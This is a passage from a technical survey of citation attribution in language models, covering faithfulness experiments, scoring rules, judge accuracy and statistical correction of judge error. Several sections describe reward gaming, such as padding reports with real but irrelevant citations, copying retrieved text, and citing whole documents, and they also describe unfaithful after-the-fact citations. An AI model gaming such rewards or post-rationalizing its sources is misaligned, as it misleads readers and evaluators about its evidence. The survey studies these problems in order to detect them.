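4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the passage and changes as little else as possible.
5. The system attaches up to five passages that together cover the queries best.

One example the researchers wrote to show the model its task is about the nasal cycle, in which airflow switches from one nostril to the other. The original text says this happens about every 45 minutes during sleep. A search finds an article that gives an average of about two hours, and the model changes the number.

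RARR works on text from any model, and it can correct mistakes as well as add sources. But it needs a series of searches and model calls for every text. It changes a claim only when it finds evidence that disagrees, so a claim stays in if the search finds nothing useful. And if the source is wrong, RARR can replace a true claim with a false one. The corrected text in the researchers' own example is slightly inaccurate, because it puts the switch at two hours "when you sleep", while the article's figure is a general average and the quoted passage does not mention sleep.

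Researchers have continued to work on this approach. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares several newer systems with RARR.

### Rewarding good citations

Trainers can also score a model's citations and use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu* for a deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Every snippet that DR Tulu retrieves has an identifier, and the model marks each claim with the identifiers of the snippets that support it. Readers can therefore go straight to a short passage, whereas most commercial agents link only to a page.

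To compute the reward, a program splits the report into claims. A second model acts as the support judge, which means that it decides whether a source supports a claim. For each claim *c*, it reads all the cited snippets together and gives two scores:

- *r*(*c*) is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
- *p*(*c*) is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not.

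A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1. It also gets *r* = 1 if it needs no citation, and *r* = 0 if it does. The two scores combine into *f*(*c*) = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 when both are 0, and the reward is

0.6 × (average of *f* over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited identifiers that exist).

A report might make four claims, of which one has full support, one has partial support, one lacks a citation it needs, and one needs no citation. Their values of *f* are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If every identifier exists, the reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

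The formula can be gamed. A report whose citations are all real but irrelevant still scores 0.4, while a report that makes the same claims without citations can score 0. And because the judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, adding a useless snippet to a good one doesn't necessarily lower the score.

Shao and colleagues mention another trick, copying retrieved text word for word. A copied sentence has perfect support, but a report made of copied sentences is a poor answer. The researchers' main defence is a second, larger reward based on rubrics, which list what a good answer to the particular question should contain. During training, another model compares DR Tulu's latest answers and updates the rubrics. If it detects that some answers consist of copied text, it can add a criterion that penalizes copying. This works only for tricks that the other model detects.

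Other measures of support have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the whole text with any document it retrieved, so they also measure how much of the original text is kept. A model could score well on *LongCite*'s measures by citing the entire document for every claim, so Zhang and colleagues also report the average length of citations. Anyone who rewards a model for support needs a second measure like these, because otherwise the model may learn to produce well-supported text that isn't useful.

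During DR Tulu's training, the researchers switched off the citation reward after 650 of 4,000 steps, because the score had levelled off and the many calls to the judge slowed training. Citation quality later fell, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. The decline suggests that a model's citations can get worse when it trains on other goals without a citation reward. In a separate comparison, however, runs with and without the reward performed about equally well overall, so most of the improvement in the answers came from the rubrics.

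Even a reward that nobody can game would measure only whether the snippets support the claim. The judge is given a claim and some snippets, so it would assign the same score whether DR Tulu took the claim from those snippets or already had the claim and attached the snippets to it.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped to produce the claim.

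Their example is a model that receives two documents and has to name the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 2 states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin", and its citation could have come about in three ways:

- The model takes the answer from Document 1 and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model remembers the answer from training, looks for a document that agrees, and cites Document 1. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
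- The model remembers the answer and cites Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears in it. The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

A reader can catch the mistake with Document 2 by opening it. But the two answers that cite Document 1 are identical on the page, so a reader can't tell them apart. An unfaithful citation to a source that agrees with the claim is an after-the-fact citation, which the researchers call post-rationalization.

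A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if *a* was among the documents the model received, *a* supports *s*, and *a* had a causal effect on *s*. Wallat and colleagues therefore regard methods that add sources afterwards as unfaithful by design. This is true of the sentences that RARR leaves unchanged, but when RARR corrects a sentence, the source causes the new wording, as with the two hours in the nostril example.

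Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether a source shaped it, so they have to change the input and see what happens. If a model relies on a document, changing the relevant fact in it should change the answer, or at least how the model arrives at it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge applied this idea by replacing dates in the passages. Similarly, adding irrelevant text should not change a citation if the answer stays the same.

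Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They asked it questions from Natural Questions and took short phrases that it had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. Among the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model now cited the altered document for it:

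- 12% of the time if the document was a random one,
- 57% of the time if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and
- 55% of the time if the model had cited it for something else.

These figures show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document. They do not show that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful, because in ordinary use nobody plants phrases in the documents. The experiment also had no control condition to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words.

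### A controlled version of the experiment

Khan and Bhuyan added this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They gave a model five passages and had it end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer, added them to a passage the sentence had not cited, and asked again. They left the originally cited passage in place.

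In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

To isolate the effect of the planted words, the researchers calculated

P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

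In their main test, the second term is zero by design. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the same input produces the same answer, and the researchers had chosen passages that this answer did not cite for the sentence. They had to measure the term when they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question. Without planted words, the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

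The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had picked these passages because they were cited, so without planting, the citation rate was 100% when any citation in the answer counted. Planting words in them lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which could be mistaken for a very high rate of unfaithful citation without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the right sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

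This does not explain why the earlier figures were so much higher. Wallat and colleagues had looked at citations for the original phrase, and the control rate for relevant but uncited passages should be close to zero. They did exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase failed to reappear, but doing the same here would raise a rate of 14% to about 22% at most. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different model, the longer planted phrases or other differences in the set-up.

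### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan ran the new experiment mainly to find out whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. Training rewarded the three agents for correct final answers, and R-Search also for steps of the search, but it did not reward citations. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the passage with the planted words. Each dataset contributed about 500 questions.

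| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model followed the planted words for about one sentence in seven on two of the Wikipedia datasets, one in eleven on the third, and one in 34 on web pages. A rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

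None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch were slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others, and all of these differences could be due to chance. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer. This is roughly what one would expect, since an agent that answered correctly lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

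The experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, such as a fall from 14% to 10%. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions. The researchers also gave every model the same passages and did not let the agents search, although they had been trained to. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a dataset, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment therefore did not test how the agents cite when they choose their own sources.

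It is also debatable whether a moved citation is unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words really are in the passage, so a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A model could also learn from the Ledger article who played the Joker and only then choose a citation by matching words, in which case the article would have shaped the answer even though the citation moved. Or it could answer from memory and keep citing the Ledger article because it fits best. The test measures how easily matching words can attract a citation, not the share of claims that came from memory.

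The researchers suggest using the test in training, by planting words and penalizing the model when it cites a passage because of them. But they always put the planted words at the end of a passage, and a model trained this way might learn to discount the ends of passages, so trainers would have to vary the position.

### Hiding the cited passages

Removing a source is a more direct way to test whether it affected the answer. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniTrace* with models that can process documents, audio and video. They kept the model's answer fixed, hid part of the input and measured how much less probable the answer became. They replaced the hidden part with blank text, silence or black frames of the same length, so that the rest of the input kept its position.

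For an answer *y* with *T* tokens and an input *x*, the average log-probability is

ℓ(*y* | *x*) = (1/*T*) Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens).

The researchers measured the effect of hiding some parts by the drop in ℓ. Hiding anything may make an answer less probable, so they subtracted the drop caused by hiding the same number of randomly chosen parts. If the result is above zero, the hidden parts mattered more than average.

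One experiment compared the parts of the input a model cited with the parts it gave the most attention. Attention is how a model weighs earlier parts of its input when it produces a token, and OmniTrace adds up these weights for each passage or each second of a recording. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on audio, hiding the parts with the most attention had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited parts. On documents it had 1.7 times the effect, and on video the two effects were about equal.

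So this model's citations often missed what had influenced its answer most, but they were not arbitrary. On documents, hiding the passages cited for a sentence lowered its average log-probability by 0.349 more than hiding random passages did, so the typical probability of each token was about 30% lower. The researchers also hid every passage in turn to find the most influential ones, and hiding those had an effect of 0.404, which is not much larger.

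The results also differ between models. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited passages and video segments mattered more than those OmniTrace picked out, but on audio the cited segments mattered less. Anyone who wants to use citations to explain a model's answers would have to test that model on the same kind of material.

Asking for citations can also have side effects. Of the 120 audio answers from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. On video questions, asking for citations lowered the model's accuracy from 72.3% to 55.3%.

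Testing a source's influence by hiding it can underestimate that influence. If two passages contain the same fact, the model can still get it from one when the other is hidden. Video has the same problem because neighbouring seconds often show much the same thing. Reading the model's attention avoids the many extra runs that hiding requires, but it needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems do not have.

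### Who needs a faithful citation

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is correct often doesn't need faithfulness. Document 1 confirms that Berlin is the capital of Germany, whether or not the model used it. Similarly, a handbook is a good reference for a dose even if the doctor remembered the dose first and looked it up afterwards. Looking for sources afterwards can also make an answer more accurate, because the search may reveal a mistake.

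Wallat and colleagues argue that this is not enough in law and medicine, where documents can be so complex that readers struggle to judge whether they support the answer and have to trust that the model used them properly. Faithfulness would solve only part of this problem, because a model can rely on a document and still misread it. For these readers, a short, exact passage that an expert can check is probably more useful than a guarantee about where the claim came from.

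A better reason for a checker to care about faithfulness is that a model can reach an answer first and then search for a source that agrees. It will often find one, especially if the question is disputed. The source may fully support the claim, but the citation doesn't show that the model considered the evidence before answering.

Anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer needs faithful citations. Suppose a hospital's system recommends a dose and cites the current guideline, and the guideline then changes. If the system took the dose from the guideline, replacing the document will correct the answer. If the dose came from its training data, the system may keep recommending the old dose while citing the new guideline. A support check would reveal that mismatch after the update, but before the update the system would pass in either case. The hospital's developers can test where the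 dose comes from by changing it in a test copy of the guideline and asking again.

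## Scoring citations step by step

Whatever led a model to its answer, a reader can still check whether the cited sources support it. Turning such checks into a score takes seven steps:

1. Open each link and get the text of the source.
2. Match any quote against that text.
3. Split the answer into claims.
4. Decide which claims need a source.
5. Decide which claims each citation covers.
6. Judge whether the sources support the claims.
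7. Add up the results.

Every step leaves room for choices, and some of them move the score by tens of points.

### Opening the source

Some links won't open, because the page has moved, sits behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors. Suppose two of ten citations fail to open and six of the other eight support their claims. Citation precision is 60% if the two count as failures and 75% if the scorer leaves them out. Leaving them out rewards a system for citing pages the scorer can't read, so it is safer to count them as failures and report how many there were. Hwang, Naik and colleagues explain in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) that ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for research reports, can give a citation half credit when only the source's title is available. That seems generous, since a title rarely establishes a specific claim.

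The judge also needs to see enough of the cited text. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, moved a window across each cited passage so that support anywhere in it counted. They warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher. Such cuts are easy to miss. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, report that in 118 of 221 selected cases their software had dropped the text containing the reference answer before the model could read it. After a repair, the software kept that text in all 221 cases.

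### Matching the quote

The strictest verbatim check compares the quote with the source character by character. It rejects invented quotes, but it also rejects genuine ones that differ only in a curly quotation mark, a double space or a hyphen at a line break. Most checkers therefore normalize both texts first, converting them to a common form. WebGPT's check, for example, ignored capitalization and spacing.

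Too much normalization can create false matches. A program that deletes all punctuation will match "15 mg" to "1.5 mg". One that ignores word boundaries will find the quote "significant effect" inside "insignificant effect". Ozturk and Aydiner had to discount an earlier experiment because their scorer, which searched for normalized strings, had accepted spurious matches. They could not rescore the experiment because the original outputs were gone. A checker should therefore match whole words, preserve digits and decimal points, and keep the original text.

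Quotes with an ellipsis need their own rule. A program can split the quote at the ellipsis and require every fragment to appear in the same source, in the same order. This test accepts many accurate quotes that a ban on ellipses would reject, but it also accepts some distorted ones. Suppose a source reads "The drug reduced deaths in mice but had no effect in people." The quote "The drug reduced deaths ... in people" passes the test but reverses the finding. Limiting the gap between fragments wouldn't help, because the quote omits only six words.

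A quote can mislead even without an ellipsis. The words "moderate drinking is safe" appear verbatim in "There is no evidence that moderate drinking is safe." The program should therefore show the judge the complete sentences that contain the quote, including any text an ellipsis skips. It should also record the result of the verbatim check separately from the judgement of support, because a page can support a claim even if the model misquoted the page.

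### Splitting the answer into claims

Liu and colleagues score whole sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. But a sentence such as "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims and may have a separate citation for each. If the sources support only one claim, the whole sentence fails, whereas scoring each claim separately would give it half credit.

The difference between scoring by claim and scoring by sentence grows with the number of claims per sentence. If each claim is fully supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, a sentence with *k* claims is fully supported with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9, that is 81% for two claims and 73% for three. For the same answers with three claims per sentence, one scorer could therefore report 90% by counting claims and another 73% by counting sentences.

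ALCE, an automatic benchmark from Gao, Yen and colleagues' *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), also scores sentences, except in list answers, where each item counts as a statement. ScholarQA-CS2 has a model extract the claims from each section of a report. These units are finer, but the score then depends on the extracting model, which can raise it by producing many trivial claims. Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs, so *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge the whole answer.

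### Deciding which claims need a source

Liu and colleagues want a source for practically every statement about the world, but Xu and colleagues exempt more. Xu and colleagues' annotators read 1,200 answers along with the passages the models had received, and decided where each statement came from. They attributed 87.0% of statements to the passages, 9.3% to reasoning or other text earlier in the answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the user's question. Only statements attributed to the passages count toward the score. If the sources fully support 60 of 100 statements, exempting 13 of the other 40 raises recall from 60% to 69%.

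Some of these exemptions are sensible. An answer that restates the question makes no new claim, and "an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" may follow by subtraction from figures that already have sources. Exempting facts the model recalls from memory is harder to defend. In one example, an answer gave the molecular formula of phenol when its passages gave only the molar mass. Xu and colleagues reason that the model had no passage to cite for the formula. That is fair if the aim is to grade how well a model cites what it was given, but the reader still gets a fact without a source.

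A scorer can also ignore every claim that has no citation. Xu and colleagues offer this as a second way of scoring, since users of commercial tools see only the cited sources. An answer with eight claims and a single citation, which happens to be good, then scores 100% instead of 12.5%. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, avoid this confusion by separating coverage, the share of claims that have a citation, from accuracy, the share of cited claims that their sources support. Recall is the product of the two:

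recall = coverage × accuracy.

A system with 90% coverage and 60% accuracy has the same 54% recall as one with 60% coverage and 90% accuracy. The first misleads readers more often, while the second more often leaves them without a source. Eswaran and colleagues also ask whether the system relied on the right source when several disagree, which neither coverage nor accuracy measures.

### Deciding which claims a citation covers

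Liu and colleagues assign a citation to the sentence in which it appears. They acknowledge that a marker after two statements might be meant for both or only for the second. The choice of rule matters most for answers that cite once per paragraph, as many human writers do. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, its recall can't exceed 25% under the sentence rule, but it can reach 100% if the citation covers the whole paragraph. To compare systems fairly, evaluators need to either apply one rule to all of them or instruct every system to cite each sentence.

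The same problem arises within a sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims and two citations, where the first source supports the whole sentence and the second supports only the second claim. The second citation is redundant under ALCE's sentence-level rule, but good when scored against the claim it supports.

### Judging support and adding up

The judge now makes two kinds of decision. For each claim, the judge decides whether its citations together fully support it. For each citation, the judge decides whether the source gives the claim full, partial or no support. Liu and colleagues calculate citation recall from the first set of decisions:

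recall = fully supported claims / claims that need a source.

Citation precision comes from the second set:

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*.

Here *N* is the number of citations and *F* is the number that give full support. *P* is the number of partially supporting citations that count. A partially supporting citation counts only if the claim's citations together fully support the claim and none of them does so alone. As in *LongCite*, citation F1 is twice the product of the two scores, divided by their sum.

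The table shows how this works for an answer with eight claims and ten citations.

| Claim | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each with full support | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Two, each with full support | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | One with full support | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | One with full support | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | Two with partial support, complete together | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | One with partial support | No | 0 |
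| 7 | One with no support | No | 0 |
| 8 | None | No | 0 |

Five of the eight claims have full support, so recall is 62.5%. Six citations each give full support, and two more together fully support claim 5, so 8 of the 10 citations count and precision is 80%. F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 70%.

Other rules give other scores for the same judgements:

- If a single source has to support the whole claim, claim 5 fails. Recall falls to 50% and precision to 60%.
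- If every partially supporting citation counts toward precision, as in ScholarQA-CS2, the citation for claim 6 also counts and precision rises to 90%.
- If a partially supported claim earns half a point, as in DR Tulu's reward, recall is 69%.
- If partial support counts as support, recall is 75%. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, merge the two in this way because the biomedical datasets they use do not distinguish them.

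Recall can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 75%, and precision from 60% to 90%, even though nobody disagrees about what any source says.

An evaluation can compute recall over many answers by pooling all their claims, which gives long answers more weight, or by averaging the answers' scores, which counts every answer equally. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has eight, four of them supported. Pooling gives a recall of 60%, while averaging gives 75%.

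F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. Swapping the example's recall and precision would leave F1 at 70%. Readers can't confirm some claims when recall is low, and they follow citations to pages that don't help when precision is low. Either score alone is also easy to inflate. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall and low precision.

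### ALCE's entailment model

Judging support by hand is slow, so ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that predicts whether one text follows from another. Let φ(*a*, *b*) be 1 if the model predicts that text *a* entails sentence *b*, and 0 otherwise. To calculate recall, a program joins all the passages that a sentence cites and gives the sentence a score of 1 if the model predicts that the joined text entails it.

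The model has no output for partial support, so precision is measured indirectly. A citation is "irrelevant" if its passage alone does not entail the sentence but the other cited passages together do. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1.

For the eight-claim answer above, ALCE's rule gives the same 80% as the rule of Liu and colleagues, but the two can differ. Suppose a sentence makes two claims, source A supports the first, and sources B and C each support the second. The rule of Liu and colleagues counts all three citations. ALCE treats B and C as irrelevant because the sentence is still fully supported when either one is removed. Only A counts, so precision is one in three, even though removing both B and C would leave the second claim unsupported.

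The scoring rule can affect results more than the model does. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's metrics and with its own. In one set-up, GPT-3.5's citation precision was 39.5% under ALCE's metrics and 72.3% under the paper's, while recall differed by only 2.4 points.

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's judgements matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The overall scores were closer than these figures suggest. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, recall was 74.7% by human judgement and 75.3% by ALCE's. A method that misjudges one sentence in seven can still produce an accurate average if its false passes and false failures cancel out.

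The judge's errors stop cancelling out when a system is optimized for its scores. The researchers sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. Recall rose 8.6 points by ALCE's measure but only 4.6 by human judgement. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the entailment model wrongly accepted. A developer who selects or trains on a judge's scores therefore needs a different judge, preferably a person, to measure the result.

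### CiteEval's objection to yes-or-no entailment

Xu and colleagues argue that entailment is the wrong test for a citation, because it considers only the claim and the cited passages. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the claim, so the citation gets full marks, even if the search also found a physics book. The test can also be too harsh. A citation that only partly supports a claim scores zero, even if it would have helped the reader and no better source was available.

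CiteEval therefore judges each citation against everything the search found. Human annotators first corrected the citations, for instance by deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and then rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well automatic scores correlated with these ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. For single statements, the correlation was 0.41 for entailment-based recall, 0.61 for a GPT-4o score that allows for partial support, and 0.73 for CiteEval's own automatic judge.

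This comparison somewhat favours CiteEval, because the annotators' guidelines covered credibility and redundancy, which entailment does not measure. The film script shows that support scores do not measure source quality. Source quality, like truth, is better scored separately from support.

### How often judges are right

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets in which people judged whether evidence supports a claim. Half of the claims in each dataset were supported. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding supported and unsupported claims.

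Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors. One of the datasets consists of human judgements that Liu and colleagues collected. The error rates that Li and colleagues report for it give the following figures:

| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | All claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, verdict only | 93% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 83% | 39% | 61% |
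| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 77% | 13% | 45% |

The correct figure in the last column is 50%. Someone auditing a search engine with these judges would have reported a recall of 80%, 61% or 45% for the same claims.

The researchers examined more than 300 errors made by GPT-3.5. About two-thirds came from overlooking details, such as a number or an event, or from failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. Some of the errors in this second group may therefore have been reasonable judgments of the text the model was given.

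Newer models still make errors. Jin and colleagues tested several on 14,274 pairs of biomedical claims and articles, each labelled as support, contradiction or not enough information. Large models, including GPT-5, averaged between 71.7% and 73.6% accuracy. Some of the errors come from the labels. For example, one claim listed several treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only some of them. The dataset labelled the pair neutral, while the researchers' own model classified it as partial agreement, which they considered acceptable.

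People also disagree. In the same study, three annotators with biomedical training labelled 100 pairs and then agreed on a consensus. Their individual labels matched the consensus for 73 to 78 pairs when they used three labels. A five-point scale captures more detail but makes judgements less repeatable, and with it they matched the consensus for only 54 to 69 pairs.

Model judges and people disagree largely because they differ in how strictly they apply the labels. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges with two people who had labelled separate samples. The judges agreed with one person on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second person had accepted, apparently because it applied the study's category for overstated claims more strictly.

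A judge's accuracy also depends on the material. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on human-labelled datasets. They measured the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, the best of the eight, but only 0.53 on a set of long answers, where a simple measure of text similarity scored 0.91. The scorer with the best average on the other datasets was also a poor choice for a new one, averaging 0.17 below the new dataset's best scorer.

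Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, avoided such collapses and scored between 0.73 and 0.92. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of the sampled claims got no usable score. So any judge model needs to be tested on the kind of answers it will score.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 claims, and choose them at random. They will both pass a claim 81% of the time and both reject it 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of claims without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

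κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two judges actually agree on 90 claims, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Had each passed only half of the claims, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.8. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two judges.

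For ALCE, kappa against human judgements was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini on five classification tasks, and an alpha of at least 0.81 among the three people it was compared with. The alpha matters because a model is unlikely to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

Two models can also agree on the wrong verdict. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 between the models but only about 0.47 between the models and people. On the claims from the search-engine audit, kappa between the models reached 0.90, yet both diverged from the human labels. Using a second model to confirm the first is therefore a weak check.

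Because kappa depends on how many claims the judges pass, a low value can reflect a lopsided sample. Calculating agreement separately for passes and rejections helps. In the example where two judges agree on 90 claims, they both pass 85, both reject 5 and disagree on 10. Agreement on passes is 2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 10), or 94%. Agreement on rejections is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 10), or 50%.

Goo and colleagues found an even wider gap on 300 cited sentences from research assistants. Three automatic judges agreed much more on which citations to pass (0.90 to 0.96) than on which to reject (0.27 to 0.30). When one judge rejected a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. An overall agreement rate would hide this disagreement, which matters to anyone relying on the rejections to find bad citations.

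### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect on the average. Let θ be the true share of supported claims. Let *s* be the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that the judge passes. The observed pass rate is then

*p* = *s*θ + *u*(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*).

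If a judge passes 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, and it passes half of a system's claims, then the share of claims that are actually supported is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 31%. Out of 1,000 claims, that means about 308 are supported. The judge passes about 292 of these and about 208 of the other 692, for a total of 500, which is half.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimates from imperfect tests. The paper also shows that the observed rate is too high when θ is below *u* / (1 − *s* + *u*) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge, the turning point is 86%. A system with a true rate of 31% appears to reach 50%, while one with a true rate of 95% appears to reach 92%. The judge's errors also shrink the gap between two systems,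 multiplying it by *s* − *u*, here 0.65, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 13.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because people have to estimate *s* and *u* from a sample of claims that they label by hand. If *n* is the number of claims the judge scored, and *m*ₛ and *m*ᵤ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the labelled sample, the standard error is approximately

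√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*u*(1 − *u*)/*m*ᵤ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*ₛ] / (*s* − *u*).

With 1,000 scored claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval around 31% is about 11 points either way. The interval around the raw 50% would be only 3 points either way, but 50% is the wrong estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from *u*, so extra labelling should go to unsupported claims. Labelling 160 unsupported claims and 40 supported ones narrows the interval to about 9.5 points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

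The correction works badly with a weak judge, because a small *s* − *u* magnifies errors in the estimates. It can also mislead when someone measures the error rates on one system and applies them to another. Suppose 60% of system A's claims and 65% of system B's are actually supported. The judge passes 95% of supported claims from both, but 30% of A's unsupported claims and only 10% of B's. The raw pass rates are 69% for A and 65% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 54% for B, so the better system appears clearly worse.

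Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed such a reversal when model judges graded answers to exam questions. The value of *s* − *u* can vary a lot between the systems a judge grades. On biology questions, one judge's value was 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's.

Error rates also change with the material, as Goo and colleagues showed when they tested five judges on 208 human-labeled scientific claims.

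| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 3% |

The researchers then ran the judges on answers from research assistants. AttrScore rejected the smallest share of citations, about 3%, and the DeBERTa model rejected the largest, between 14% and 18%. AttrScore therefore passed about 97% of these citations, although it had passed only 90% of the supported claims in the labelled set. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an impossible true rate of 116%. The DeBERTa model passed more than 80% of the citations, but only 25% of the supported claims in the labelled set. The error rates from the labelled claims do not apply to the research assistants' answers, so nobody can use them to tell which rejection rate is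 closest to the truth.

The same problem affects attempts to catch individual bad citations. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off on AttrScore's scores that would catch 90% of unsupported citations, using passages from elsewhere in the same paper as examples of bad sources. The cut-off caught only 37% of harder cases, where people had labelled a claim as unsupported by its source. A new cut-off based on realistic examples restores the intended rate, but more citations then need human review.

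The remedy for both problems is to label a sample of claims from the system under test. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++ that uses such a sample directly:

θ = share supported in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all claims − judge's pass rate on the sample).

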